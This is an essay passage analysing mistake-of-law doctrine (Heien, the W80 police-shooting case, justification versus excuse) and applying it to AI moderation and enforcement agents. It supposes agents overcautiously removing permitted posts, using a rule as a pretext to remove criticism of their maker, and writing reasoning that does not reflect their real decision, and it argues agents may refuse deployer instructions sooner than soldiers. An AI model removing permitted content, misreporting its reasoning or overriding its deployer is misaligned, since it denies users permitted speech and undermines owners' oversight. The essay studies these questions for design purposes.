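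How section 3.09 fits with *Heien* is less clear. If a reasonable misreading can make an arrest lawful, as some courts have held since 2014, then an officer who believed the arrest was lawful was right about that, so the section does not apply. The drafters probably did not foresee this, because they wrote when courts generally treated an arrest for a non-existent offence as illegal. A state could also make the arrest unlawful under its own rules even if the Fourth Amendment allows it.

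### Burglars who trusted the White House

Some people misjudge what the law allows because an official has told them to act. In September 1971 Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez broke into the office of the psychiatrist Lewis Fielding to look for files on his patient Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. They had been recruited by Howard Hunt, who worked at the White House and had been Barker's superior in the CIA. Hunt told them the break-in was a matter of national security. The trial judge ruled out a defence based on their trust in Hunt's authority, and a jury convicted both men of conspiring to violate Fielding's constitutional rights.

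In *United States v. Barker* (1976), a federal appeals court reversed the convictions by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Wilkey compared the men to bystanders whom a police officer calls on to help with an arrest. He would have allowed the defence if the facts gave them good reason to rely on Hunt's apparent authority and some legal theory made it reasonable to think Hunt had it. Judge Merhige relied on the rule that excuses people who trust an official statement of the law. Judge Leventhal dissented because he did not think Hunt was the kind of official whose word could excuse them.

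Leventhal's objection seems right about official statements. Hunt was not responsible for interpreting the law of searches, any more than a game and fisheries official is responsible for interpreting a gun law. Wilkey's version avoids this problem because it concerns who has the power to give an order. An AI enforcer could face the same question. If a forum agent's prompt contains a message, purportedly from the owners, with an order to remove every post about doctors, the agent would be judged under Wilkey's test by whether it had good grounds to believe the message came from the owners and whether an owner could have given such an order.

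### Damages and "clearly established" law

American officials sued for damages over a violation of someone's rights can usually claim qualified immunity. Under *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), this protects officials who use their discretion unless they violate "clearly established" rights that a reasonable person would have known about. According to an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Heien v. North Carolina* (2015), federal appeals courts mostly apply this test by counting earlier decisions and asking whether there are enough that the official should have known the conduct was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has described the immunity as protecting everyone except "the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law".

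Roberts and Kagan both insisted that *Heien* is less forgiving than qualified immunity, which protects officers from having to pay damages. A misreading can therefore be bad enough to make an arrest illegal without making the officer liable for damages. Logan cites a 2017 case against the city of Albuquerque in which a federal appeals court reached that result.

In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court required judges in immunity cases to decide first whether the official had violated a right, and only then whether that right was clearly established. The order matters because a judge who decides only that the law was unclear leaves it unclear, so the next official who does the same thing is immune too. In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the Court made the order optional because judges had been spending time on difficult constitutional questions that didn't affect who won, though it still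 thought that starting with the right was often useful.

*Heien* creates the same problem for ordinary statutes. Sotomayor warned that courts would stop interpreting laws and decide only whether an officer's interpretation was reasonable. She pointed out that if Heien's own case had come up after the ruling, the state's Court of Appeals would not have needed to decide how many brake lights a car must have. Logan found that many courts have since left the meaning of the law open. In 2022, for example, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said that its task was not to find the correct interpretation of a state law. Federal judges have some excuse, because only a state's own courts can settle what its statutes mean. A state's highest court does not have that excuse, as a dissenting judge in New York complained when his colleagues left a traffic law uninterpreted.

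A forum's appeals team could make the same mistake. If it rejects a complaint about the statin post only because the agent's reading was understandable, it leaves both the members and the agent without an answer on whether the next such post is allowed. Settling the rule's meaning first, as *Saucier* once required of courts, would take the team little effort, since the owners can explain their rule in a sentence without weighing constitutional questions.

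### How far courts have taken *Heien*

Logan collected 276 decisions from December 2014 to June 2023 in which state and lower federal courts applied *Heien* to a police mistake of law. The courts found the mistake reasonable in 184 of them, or 67 percent. They did so about as often for arrests (25 of 35) as for stops (159 of 241), although an arrest is much more intrusive and *Heien* concerned only a stop. The alleged offences included trespass, fare evasion, drinking in public and breaking a farmers' market's rules on the use of space. Some courts have even used *Heien* to forgive mistakes about the Fourth Amendment, such as when police may take blood without a warrant, although the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled out using it for such mistakes.

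Logan concludes that Kagan was wrong to expect such findings to be exceedingly rare. The 184 decisions in eight and a half years do not quite prove this on their own, because American police make millions of traffic stops every year. But most mistaken stops never reach a judge. Drivers have little reason to go to court if the police search them and let them go, and many defendants plead guilty before anyone rules on the stop.

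The individual cases are better evidence. In Kentucky, an officer stopped a car because he thought the law required headlights from thirty minutes before sunset, when it clearly required them from thirty minutes after. In California, police arrested a cyclist under an ordinance against cycling on sidewalks "fronting any commercial business", although the nearest business was across the street. The court called the ordinance clear and unambiguous but thought it reasonable for officers to read it broadly. Neither law was hard to interpret in the way Kagan had in mind.

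A New York case is a closer parallel to automated enforcement. An officer stopped a cyclist for not keeping to the right. The statute made an exception for cyclists preparing to turn left, as this one was, but the text displayed on the officer's laptop omitted it. The court upheld the stop. Kagan would presumably have disagreed, since the full statute was clear and she gave no weight to faulty instructions from the police department. Under her approach, a department cannot make a stop lawful by giving its officers the wrong text. By the same reasoning, a forum that leaves half a rule out of its agent's prompt cannot defend the resulting removals as reasonable, even if the agent did its best with what it had.

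Courts also disagree about whether the test is how a reasonable judge, a layperson or a trained police officer could have read the statute. At least five states have rejected *Heien* under their own constitutions. New Jersey's Supreme Court, for example, held in 2021 that it is not reasonable to restrict someone's liberty for behaviour that no actual law condemns. New Jersey also has the broader defence for citizens who study the law diligently and get it wrong, so they may, at least on paper, get more leniency there than an equally careful officer.

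### Do officers get more leniency than drivers?

Drivers who misread the law are usually shown less leniency than officers who do. Dery and Vasquez (2015), in *Why Should an "Innocent Citizen" Shoulder the Burden of an Officer's Mistake*, call this double standard "precisely backwards", because it demands more of laypeople than of the professionals who enforce the law. Most traffic offences require no guilty state of mind, so a driver who reasonably misreads the brake-light law still has to pay the fine. They add that courts normally resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, under a principle called lenity. *Heien* instead lets the state benefit from ambiguity it created.

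The same statute can be clear enough to give citizens fair warning and ambiguous enough to excuse police who misread it. The law professor Richard McAdams called this "an ugly double standard", in a passage quoted in *Heien's Mistake of Law* (Kinports, 2016). McAdams also argued that the government as a whole never makes reasonable mistakes of law, because a reasonable legislature would write laws that a reasonable officer can understand.

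Marrero's case shows how much more forgiving the law can be of a police officer's mistake than of a defendant's. Half the judges who considered the exemption agreed with his reading, so it would almost certainly have passed Kagan's test. *Heien* would have protected a police stop based on an equally doubtful reading of a statute, but Marrero could not even put his mistake to the jury.

Roberts answered the charge of unfairness by arguing that citizens generally cannot escape punishment by misreading the law, and the government cannot impose punishment by misreading it either. He called this the "true symmetry". If the law required only one brake light, Darisse could not issue a valid ticket for having only one, however reasonable his mistake. Kinports objects that this symmetry compares one defendant with another and leaves out the police. Dery and Vasquez object that the ticket is often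 irrelevant. In the studies they cite, between a third and just over half of traffic stops led to a ticket. In one Ohio case, an officer let a speeding driver off without a ticket, then asked to search the car because he needed the practice.

Roberts is right that *Heien* does not let anyone convict a driver of an offence that doesn't exist. But the driver still has to undergo the stop, and whatever the police find can lead to a conviction for something else. The complaint is strongest because officers could more easily have avoided the mistake. Kinports points out that they deal with the same laws every day, receive legal training, can ask prosecutors for advice and may have computers that show them the text. There are also a limited number of traffic laws to learn, unlike the endless combinations of facts an officer can meet on the road.

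*Heien* may also weaken an officer's reasons to learn the law. Logan argues that officers who were unsure of the law used to hold back for fear of losing the evidence, and now have a reason to go ahead and hope a court will forgive them. Roberts replied that only reasonable mistakes are excused. But courts ignore what the officer knew, so when a statute is unclear, an officer who never opened the traffic code gets the same protection as one who studied it. Kahan's argument that excusing reasonable mistakes encourages people to study the law doesn't help much here, because it depends on treating careful people better than careless ones.

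The *Harvard Law Review* comment describes a worse possibility. Illinois law did not make clear whether drivers had to signal, or were even allowed to, on a sharp bend where the road changed its name. An officer could wait to see what a driver did, then stop the driver under whichever reading made that a violation. An AI enforcer could have the same effect without any scheme. If its interpretation of an unclear rule varies from one run to the next, it may remove one post on Monday for including a disclaimer and another on Tuesday for lacking one. Each reading might be defensible, but no member could comply with both.

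Kinports would excuse an officer's misreading only if the officer relied on an independent and authoritative interpretation, such as an appeal court's ruling that a higher court later overturned. Even a local prosecutor's advice might not qualify, because the prosecutor belongs to the law enforcement team.

### Acting before anyone has ruled

The best reply to these critics is that officers often have to act before a court has said what a law means. Roberts adapted Hart's example of vehicles in the park. A ban on vehicles either covers Segways or it does not, but an officer must decide quickly the first time one whizzes by. No appellate court had interpreted the brake-light law when Darisse saw the Escort. Courts wait for a dispute before they rule, so someone has to decide whether to enforce an unclear law before anyone knows what it means, which Dery and Vasquez say turns citizens into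 guinea pigs.

The reply is weaker than it looks even for the police. Darisse had followed the car for miles before he saw the broken light, and he could have looked up the brake-light law on any day before that. Logan found that police often misapply laws when there is no hurry. In a New Jersey case about tinted windows on out-of-state cars, a federal court noted that the question comes up often on the highways there and thought the officers should at least have checked before arresting a driver. Sotomayor added that the strict rule would not punish officers who guessed wrong; Darisse would have faced no penalty if Heien had won.

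Many AI enforcers need the reply even less. A forum agent that is unsure about the statin post can leave it up and ask the owners, who wrote the rule and can say what it covers. Their answer would be far more authoritative than anything a prosecutor could tell a police officer. Automated fines are usually not urgent. A traffic authority can settle what the rule means before switching on its cameras, and can recheck a doubtful case before sending a fine. Even under *Heien*, a fine for conduct that broke no law would be invalid.

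But if an agent referred every doubtful post to the owners, they would soon be doing the moderating themselves. The automated check on Claude Code hands decisions back to the user after repeated blocks, whether or not it is unsure of a rule. This limits the damage from a persistent misreading. An agent also has to recognise that a question is open to ask about it, so one that confidently reads "advice" to include funny stories about doctors will not ask.

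Waiting can also be dangerous. An agent may not have time to ask whether a rule covers a command that would delete a company's database or a post that gives out someone's home address. *Heien* suggests a workable compromise because it separates the stop from the ticket. An agent with a defensible reading and good reason to hurry could hold the command or hide the post while it asks, but should not suspend the account or make the removal final until someone with authority has confirmed the reading. A short hold is usually a much smaller burden than a roadside stop and search, but it could still do a lot of harm if the agent holds thousands of innocent posts or nobody answers its questions for a week.

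## Is a reasonable misreading justified or only excused?

Suppose the forum's agent removes the post about stopping statins before an operation, based on a defensible reading of the advice rule. A week later, the appeals team decides that such posts may stay. Few people would blame a human moderator who had made the same decision, but they could still disagree about whether the removal was justified, because it was permissible given the information the agent had, or was wrong from the start and only excused.

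*Heien* leans towards treating a reasonable misreading as justified in traffic stops. Criminal law theorists have argued about the general question since the 1970s, mostly using examples of people who defend themselves against someone harmless.

### The woman and the meter-reader

A man who has come to read the meter circles a woman's house. She has good grounds to believe that he is about to kill her and that she can save herself only by shooting him. Kent Greenawalt, in *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984), held that she is justified in shooting because she has good reasons at the time for what she does. The philosopher Marcia Baron has defended a similar position. Hurd's *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* (1999) sets out Greenawalt's view in detail before attacking it.

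Greenawalt's best example relies on the fact that people can act only on the evidence they have. A firefighter burns down a row of houses to keep a forest fire from reaching a town, but the forest fire dies out before it gets there. It would be strange to tell the firefighter that burning the houses was wrong, since we would want the next firefighter to do the same.

American law mostly agrees with Greenawalt. In 1962 New York's highest court ruled against a man named Young, who had tried to rescue a teenager from two men who turned out to be plain-clothes police officers. The court held that anyone who goes to another person's aid does so "at his own peril". The state legislature later enacted a defence, called justification, for people who reasonably believe such force is necessary.

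This view is hardest to accept from the meter-reader's side. Christopher (1994), in *Mistake of Fact in the Objective Theory of Justification*, discusses an example from George Fletcher in which Dan attacks Allan because he reasonably but wrongly believes that Allan is attacking him. The law generally allows self-defence only against unlawful force, so Fletcher argues that if Dan's force is justified and Allan realises this, Allan may not fight back, even though he has done nothing wrong. Greenawalt answers that both sides can be justified, so the meter-reader may return fire. The legal philosopher Charles Fried called such conflicts "unfortunate but in no sense a contradiction". That position is coherent, but it means that Allan cannot work out whether he may fight back from the fact that Dan is justified.

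### Only the facts justify

Paul Robinson defends the "deeds" theory, under which an act is justified if it avoids a greater harm, whatever the person believed. The woman who shot the meter-reader avoided no harm, so she has at most an excuse. Robinson separates rules for citizens about what they may do from rules for courts about whom to blame. "You may hit if you are being attacked" is a rule for citizens. A rule that excuses people who wrongly thought they were under attack is for judges and juries. Fletcher also thinks the woman has only an excuse, and according to Christopher, the law in much of continental Europe takes the same position.

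Hurd supports this side by arguing that the opposing view is circular. If an act is justified whenever the actor reasonably believes it is justified, it is unclear what the actor believes. There must be some truth about when killing is permissible that does not depend on the belief, or the evidence would not be evidence of anything. Greenawalt's defenders can reply that the woman's belief is about an attack, and that a reasonable belief in an attack makes shooting permissible, which is not circular. That reply is much harder to make for someone who is mistaken about what the rule permits.

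Ferzan, in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?* (2012), raises a difficulty for Robinson with three people who act on misleading appearances. Alex runs a red light to get a violently sick passenger to hospital, but the passenger is only hungover. Darryl shoots Carl, who is raising a knife to throw at him but would have changed his mind. Ellen is out jogging when a stranger grabs her arm, trying to return her keys, and she stabs him. On Ferzan's reading, Robinson's definitions clear Alex and Darryl of wrongdoing but give Ellen only an excuse, even though all three acted reasonably and were mistaken.

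Robinson could make the view consistent by saying that all three have only an excuse. But people could not reliably follow the resulting rule, because nobody facing a raised knife can know whether the attacker will relent.

The general public seems closer to Robinson's view. In *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, Robinson and Darley (1998) found in experiments that lay intuitions fit the deeds theory and not the theory based on the actor's reasons. This does not prove the deeds theory, but it weakens Greenawalt's claim that ordinary usage supports his view.

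### Right by luck

The deeds theory has its own awkward case, a person who does the right thing without knowing it. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubts that theorists can document a real example other than *R v Dadson* (1850). Dadson, a constable guarding a wood, shot and wounded a thief who was running away with stolen timber. An officer could lawfully shoot at an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only for repeat offenders. The thief was a repeat offender, but Dadson did not know it. The court held that the shooting was not justified.

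On Robinson's theory, the act was justified. Hurd accepts the same result in a case of Greenawalt's, in which Sue shoots David out of malice, unaware that he is about to shoot her. Hurd thinks Sue's act was permissible but that a court should convict her of attempted murder. Westen, who also sides with Robinson, points out that the two camps agree that people like Sue deserve punishment. They disagree about whether to punish them for an attempt or for the completed crime.

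Gardner (1996), in *Justifications and Reasons*, holds that an act is justified only if there is a good enough reason for it and the person acts for that reason. *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry, similarly holds that a patient is not justified in hitting a doctor out of anger about the bill, even if the doctor, unknown to the patient, is about to inject air into the patient's veins.

Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, develops a stricter view that he finds in Gardner's later work, on which a justification requires everything that an excuse requires and also that the facts support the act. For example, a surgeon might operate on a patient's eyes to improve their sight, wrongly believing that the patient has not consented. The surgeon had a good reason and acted for it, but is not justified on this view, because the surgeon would have had no excuse if the patient had refused.

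An AI enforcer can also be right by luck. Suppose the agent wrongly reads the advice rule as banning every mention of medicine, and removes the post asking how much ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. That post did break the rule. Robinson's theory gives the right answer for the poster, who has no complaint about losing the post. The owners should still worry, because on the same reading the agent will remove a member's news about a job in a pharmacy. If they judge the agent by how many of its removals survive an appeal, they will count the ibuprofen removal as a success. Edwards's view is therefore the better guide for checking the agent.

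### What depends on the label

A defendant with a complete defence goes free whether it is a justification or an excuse. According to *§ 17.05 Justification versus Excuse*, from Dressler's textbook, the drafters of the Model Penal Code doubted that they could draw a sensible line between the two and thought trying would overcomplicate the Code. On Edwards's view, the label makes no difference to who should be convicted, because everyone with a justification also meets the conditions for an excuse. The distinction matters more to the other people the act affects.

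The answer can determine, for example, whether the person on the receiving end may resist. People may not use force against a lawful arrest, but they may defend themselves against an insane attacker, because the attack is unlawful even though the attacker has an excuse. On the forum, resisting would mean posting the statin question again. If the removal was justified, the second post looks like defiance, but if the agent only had an excuse, the member is repeating a question that the rule allows.

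But a forum can reasonably ask members to appeal before they repost, whether the misreading was justified or only excused. Greenawalt imagines that police arrest an innocent woman, Megan, on a warrant supported by strong evidence. Hurd accepts that Megan may have to submit to the arrest and clear her name in court, because legal institutions depend on people doing so. She adds that this may not hold if the process is long and likely to convict an innocent person. Similarly, a forum that takes months to answer appeals has a weak case for asking members to wait.

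The choice between "justified" and "excused" also affects whether others may help the agent. Ferzan describes Robinson's view of a case in which Betty reasonably but wrongly thinks that Carla is attacking her. On this view, Donald, who is watching, should not throw Betty a weapon, because there is no attack to stop. Similarly, a moderator who knows that the statin post is allowed should not help the agent by deleting copies of it. The agent's excuse also does not cover a member who reports a rival's harmless post in words chosen to trigger a misreading.

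Compensation depends less on whether an act was justified or only excused. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm. The Minnesota court thought this was prudent but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), Illinois hunters had to pay for a dog they had shot after honestly mistaking it for a wolf. The crew had a justification and the hunters had at most an excuse, yet both cases ended in damages. Gardner's view helps explain the first result, because he holds that a justification outweighs the reasons against an act but does not cancel them, so there is still a loss to regret. A driver who pays a fine because a traffic authority misread its own rule should get the money back whether the misreading was justified or only excused.

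For the forum, the difference between a justified and an excused removal matters most when similar posts come up later. Under a traditional test, which Hurd defends, an act is justified only if we would recommend it to others in similar circumstances. If the statin removal passes this test, the owners can add it to the agent's prompt as an example, and the agent will remove the next such post too. If the removal was only excused, they should restore the post, cancel any warning on the member's account and tell the agent not to repeat the decision, without treating the agent as careless.

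Greenawalt could object that his view does not turn the removal into a precedent, because once the appeals team has ruled, an agent that has the ruling no longer has the same reasons to remove such posts. That is true, but members told that a removal was "justified" will probably think the post broke the rule. Robinson (1996) makes a similar point about criminal law in *Competing Theories of Justification*, arguing that the deeds theory better communicates to the public what conduct the law allows.

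### Mistakes of fact and misreadings

Whether an action based on a reasonable mistake of fact is justified or only excused depends on what the owners authorised. The officer who arrests Megan may well be justified even though she is innocent, because the law permits arrests on good evidence and everyone knows that some innocent people will be arrested as a result. Suppose the forum's owners tell the agent to hide any post that appears to seek medical advice until someone has checked it. Hiding the mistranslated Spanish post is then justified, as long as the agent had good grounds to trust its translation. But if the owners authorised permanent deletion only for posts that actually break the rule, a reasonable translation error excuses the agent for deleting the post without justifying the deletion.

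Hurd's circularity argument is much stronger for a misreading, because a misreading is a mistake about the permission itself. If a reasonable belief about what the rule permits could make a removal permissible, the rule would permit whatever the agent reasonably thought it permitted. Two agents with different reasonable readings could then both be right about the same post, with one removing it and the other putting it back. People can use the rule to check an agent's reading only if the rule is independent of that reading. A reasonable misreading should therefore normally count as an excuse, even where an equally reasonable mistake of fact would count as a justification.

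The statin post is the most serious problem for this argument. It falls in what Hart called the penumbra, where a rule's wording doesn't settle whether the rule applies, so there may have been no correct answer until the appeals team gave one. In that case, the removal wasn't wrong from the start, because the team created the answer rather than discovering it.

This objection succeeds if the owners had told the agent to use its own judgement on unclear posts. The agent then had the authority to decide, so it was justified in removing the post at the time. The later ruling works like an amendment to the rule, although the owners may still want to restore the post out of fairness. But the objection fails if the forum had left such posts up for years, because that practice had already settled the question. It also fails if the owners had told the agent to remove only clear violations. The agent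 then went beyond its instructions by removing an unclear post, and its defensible reading can only excuse that.

### Following a bad order

An agent can also remove the wrong post because it correctly read a badly written rule, as it did when the owners' rule covered every question about professional advice. Hurd considers whether a person's role can make obeying such a rule right. A prison guard might be right to stop every escape, even by a prisoner fleeing a murderous cellmate who plans to surrender once safe. If so, an agent whose job is to apply the owners' rules may be fully justified in applying a badly written one.

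There must be a limit to this, and military lawyers have the most experience in drawing one. Under the Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if they had a legal obligation to obey the order, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The treaty counts every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

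A well-known description of such orders comes from an Israeli case about men enforcing a curfew. In October 1956 the army brought forward the start of the curfew in the village of Kafr Qasim, too late to warn people who were already out at work. Border police had orders to shoot anyone outside after it began, and they killed nearly fifty villagers coming home. The military court that convicted several of the men held that a manifestly unlawful order has, in effect, a black flag flying over it. The police had read the curfew correctly, since the villagers were out after it began, but that did not excuse the killings.

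In the American prosecution of William Calley for the My Lai massacre, the test was whether a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful. A similar test could work for an AI agent's instructions. The wrong should be serious and obvious from the instruction and the facts the agent has, without difficult legal argument. "Publish the home address of any member who criticises the owners" would fail this test on any forum. An instruction to fine drivers with foreign-sounding names, regardless of what the camera shows, would also fail. The clumsy advice rule would pass, because owners are entitled to remove even harmless posts from their forum.

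An agent should arguably refuse sooner than a soldier would. Soldiers may have seconds to decide and can face a court martial for disobeying, while a forum agent can usually leave a post up and ask. Also, the test refers to ordinary understanding partly because soldiers are not lawyers, and a language model may know much more law than they do.

But an agent often knows less about its situation. An instruction to delete a year of messages from a company's server could be routine housekeeping or the destruction of evidence, and the agent may not be able to tell which from the prompt. If the agent refused whenever it could imagine a bad motive, the deployer would no longer set the policy. In a case like this, the agent should ask before it deletes anything. It should refuse outright when no plausible explanation from the deployer could make the instruction acceptable.

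## Is an honest mistake enough, or must it be reasonable?

An agent that misreads a rule usually has an excuse if a careful agent could have misread it the same way. It is less clear whether a sincere but careless mistake should be excused. For police officers in England who use force, the UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that a mistake had to be reasonable, but in 2026 the government changed the rule so that an honest mistake is enough.

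### The shooting of Jermaine Baker

In late 2015 the Metropolitan Police learned of a plot to free two prisoners from a van on its way to Wood Green Crown Court in London. Police had caught the two men with a loaded sub-machine gun and a loaded handgun, and had intelligence that the rescuers would also carry guns. On 11 December, firearms officers approached a stolen Audi parked near the court. Its windows had steamed up, so the officers could not see how many men were inside or what they were doing.

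An officer known as W80 opened the front passenger door and pointed his gun at Jermaine Baker. W80 said that Baker had been ordered to put his hands on the dashboard but moved them quickly towards a bag on his chest. W80 thought Baker was reaching for a gun and fired once, killing him. There was no gun in the bag, but there was an imitation sub-machine gun in the back of the car. These facts come from the Supreme Court judgment by Lloyd-Jones and Stephens (2023) in *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General*.

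The police watchdog, now called the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), accepted that W80's belief was honest but thought a disciplinary panel could find it unreasonable. Audio recordings suggested that some officers had told Baker to put his hands up, which could explain why his hands were moving. His wrist wound suggested his hand was at about neck height, with the palm towards the windscreen. W80 had also fired almost as soon as he opened the door.

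Prosecutors decided not to charge any officer. A public inquiry concluded in 2022 that W80 had honestly believed he needed to shoot and that the killing was lawful. But W80 could still lose his job if police disciplinary rules required his belief to be reasonable as well.

### Honest, reasonable or correct

In self-defence cases, English courts ask what the defendant believed was happening, and then whether the force used was reasonable given that belief. People disagree about which mistaken beliefs a defendant may rely on.

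The criminal courts accept any honest belief. In *R v Williams* (1983), Gladstone Williams saw a man dragging a youth along the street while the youth shouted for help. He stepped in to stop what he took for an assault, and a fight followed. The man had in fact grabbed the youth after seeing him mug a woman. The trial judge told the jury that only a reasonable mistake could be a defence, and they convicted Williams. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because a court must judge defendants on the facts as they believed them to be, even if that belief was unreasonable.

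As in Cheek, the jury may still treat the unreasonableness of a belief as evidence that the defendant never held it. Parliament put both parts of this approach into the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008. The exception is for defendants whose mistake came from drink or drugs they chose to take.

Civil courts are stricter. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), a claim over another fatal police shooting, Lord Scott considered three possible tests.

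1. The defendant honestly believed that an attack was coming.
2. The defendant honestly believed it, and any mistake was a reasonable one to make.
3. There really was an imminent risk of attack.

Lord Scott thought the honest test suited criminal law, which generally should not punish people for honest mistakes. A civil court has to balance one person's rights against another's, and he found it unacceptable for someone to lose the right not to be attacked because another person made a careless mistake. The House of Lords therefore chose the reasonable test for civil claims. Lord Scott also saw a good deal of merit in requiring a real risk of attack, since even a reasonable mistake is not the victim's fault. Nobody had argued for that test, so he left the question open.

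All of these cases involved mistakes of fact. The honest-belief test would not help an officer who knew that a car thief was unarmed and running away but thought the law allowed him to shoot, because the court decides for itself what force is reasonable. Anyone who excuses an AI agent for every honest misreading of a rule is therefore more generous than the court was in *Williams*. The closest precedents are the cases about Smith's floorboards and Cheek's taxes, where an honest mistake of law was a defence only because of the state of mind those offences required.

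### The Supreme Court chooses the reasonable test

The police disciplinary rules said that force had to be "necessary, proportionate and reasonable in all the circumstances". They did not say whether this meant the circumstances as the officer honestly saw them or as a reasonable officer would have seen them. When W80 challenged the disciplinary case against him, the High Court chose the honest-belief test. The Court of Appeal rejected both tests and said a panel should just apply the words of the rule.

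Lloyd-Jones and Stephens thought the Court of Appeal had asked for something impossible, because a panel cannot decide whether a shot was necessary until it knows which circumstances to assume. If it assumes Baker was reaching for a gun, the shot may have been necessary, but the answer could be very different if he was raising his hands in surrender.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that the mistake must be reasonable. One reason was that earlier rules had told officers never to "knowingly" use more force than was reasonable, and the 2008 version dropped that word. Another was the purpose of the 2008 rules, which moved police discipline away from a court-martial model and towards ordinary employment practice, with more emphasis on learning. If an honest belief ended the case, a panel could never examine whether the officer should have avoided the mistake. The judges added that the remedy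 for an unreasonable mistake might be retraining or a different post, though a panel could still impose sanctions.

The judges also considered officers who rely on bad intelligence, drawing on *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), a case about arrests. Under *O'Hara*, a court asks whether the information in the officer's mind at the time gave reasonable grounds for suspicion. The officer can rely on a briefing that later turns out to be wrong. By the same approach, a panel would judge W80 as someone who had been told to expect armed men.

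W80's hearing began in October 2025, almost ten years after the shooting. According to the IOPC's *Disciplinary panel finds Met officer who shot Jermaine Baker has no case* (2025), the panel dismissed the allegation after hearing the evidence against him. The panel had not yet published its reasons, but the result suggests that the reasonableness test allows for decisions made in a hurry.

### The government returns to the honest test

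By then the government had ordered a review of the test. In October 2024 a jury acquitted Martyn Blake, a police sergeant, of murdering Chris Kaba, whom he had shot dead in London in 2022. Ministers asked Tim Godwin, a former senior police officer, and Adrian Fulford, a former appeal judge, whether police discipline should go back to the honest test. *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* (2025) said it should.

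They doubted that the government had meant to change the test in 2008, because it had neither consulted anyone nor told police chiefs. They also thought the Supreme Court was wrong to tie learning to misconduct findings. A police force can retrain an officer, take away their firearms duties or rewrite its guidance without finding anyone guilty of misconduct. For example, the national guidance on armed policing changed after the inquiry into Baker's death, even though the inquiry had found the shooting lawful.

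Their evidence that the reasonable test was driving officers away is weaker. Police chiefs told the review that England and Wales had lost 583 armed officers, or 8.8 percent, since April 2019, but that decline began four years before the Supreme Court's ruling. Godwin and Fulford accepted that the ruling was only part of the explanation, and wrote that statistics mattered much less to their conclusions than they had expected.

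The IOPC objected that officers who repeatedly used force because of unreasonable beliefs could stay in their jobs. Inquest, a charity that works with bereaved families, worried about an officer who honestly sees a Black man as dangerous because of a racial stereotype. Godwin and Fulford answered that a panel would probably not believe an officer who claimed to hold such a belief, and that it could punish discrimination as a separate breach. The first answer doesn't address unconscious bias, because an officer with that bias really does see a threat. A discrimination charge is a better answer, but proving discrimination is harder than showing that the officer had no good grounds for the belief.

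The government accepted the recommendation. In the Home Office's *Rule change to support police facing dangerous situations*, published on 24 October 2025, the head of the Metropolitan Police welcomed the end of judgement by "frame by frame hindsight". But a panel that follows *O'Hara* considers only what the officer knew at the time, so it should not use hindsight anyway.

The House of Lords debated the change in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records that Baroness O'Loan proposed writing the reasonable test into the disciplinary rules. She feared that panels would otherwise never identify unreasonable beliefs, "however dangerous and widespread", and noted that police had recorded over 812,000 uses of force in a year. Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, replied that W80 had waited ten years to learn there was no case against him.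 His complaint was mainly about delay, although the dispute over the test caused much of it. The minister, Baroness Levitt, said officers needed confidence and consistency, and O'Loan withdrew her amendment.

The honest-belief test has applied since 30 June 2026. *Police misconduct and use of force*, by the law firm Weightmans, quotes the new rule, under which officers may use force only "when they honestly believe this to be necessary". The force must also be necessary, proportionate and reasonable. On Weightmans' reading, this is judged on the facts as the officer honestly believed them to be.

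The reasonable test still formally covers allegations that reached the authorities before that date. But the IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) tells decision-makers to drop cases that depend on that test, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. In August the IOPC (2026) withdrew its case against Blake. The argument may not be over, since the Home Office began a wider review of police accountability on 30 July. The campaign group StopWatch UK (2026) warned in its newsletter, *August 2026*, that measures to reassure the police can make the public less safe.

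### Three tests for a forum agent

Suppose again that the forum's agent removes "What is the strangest advice a doctor ever gave you?" because it reads the advice rule as covering stories. Under the honest test, it has an excuse if it really did read the rule that way. Under the reasonable test, it probably has none, because the wording hardly supports that reading. If only a correct reading excuses the agent, then once the appeals team has decided that posts like the statin post may stay, the agent has no excuse for removing that one either, even though careful people could disagree about it.

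Lord Scott's reasoning suggests using different tests for different purposes. A member who wants a post back should get it if the removal was wrong, however understandable the mistake. The owners need the reasonable test when they decide whether to trust the agent with the next thousand posts. The honest test helps catch an agent that cites the advice rule as a pretext, perhaps to remove criticism of the company that built it. Failing this test is a very serious fault, though passing it is little reason to trust an agent.

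Most of the British arguments for the honest test do not apply to AI agents, which have no careers to lose and cannot decline to volunteer for firearms duty. Something like the chilling effect could still occur if the owners penalised wrongful removals so heavily that the agent stopped removing even clear requests for medical advice. The owners could fix that by adjusting how much each kind of error counts, without excusing careless readings.

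Godwin and Fulford's point about learning applies to AI agents too. The owners can investigate any mistake without first finding the agent at fault. But they still have to ask whether a careful agent would have made the same mistake, because the answer affects whether they should look for the fault in the rule or in the agent.

### How could anyone tell that a model was sincere?

A workable test of an AI agent's sincerity is whether the reading of the rule it gives for a decision actually produced that decision. A model's written reasoning can't simply be treated like W80's statement to investigators, because the agent might have removed the post for containing the word "doctor" and then written a plausible argument about the meaning of "advice".

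Running the agent on similar posts shows whether it is consistent, but an agent that reacts to the word "doctor" would be consistent too. The owners need posts that would get different results under the two explanations, such as "What is the strangest hat a doctor ever wore?" and "What is the worst advice an architect ever gave you?" An agent that reads the rule as covering stories about professional advice should leave the hat post up and remove the architect post. If it does the opposite, the word "doctor" is the more likely cause.

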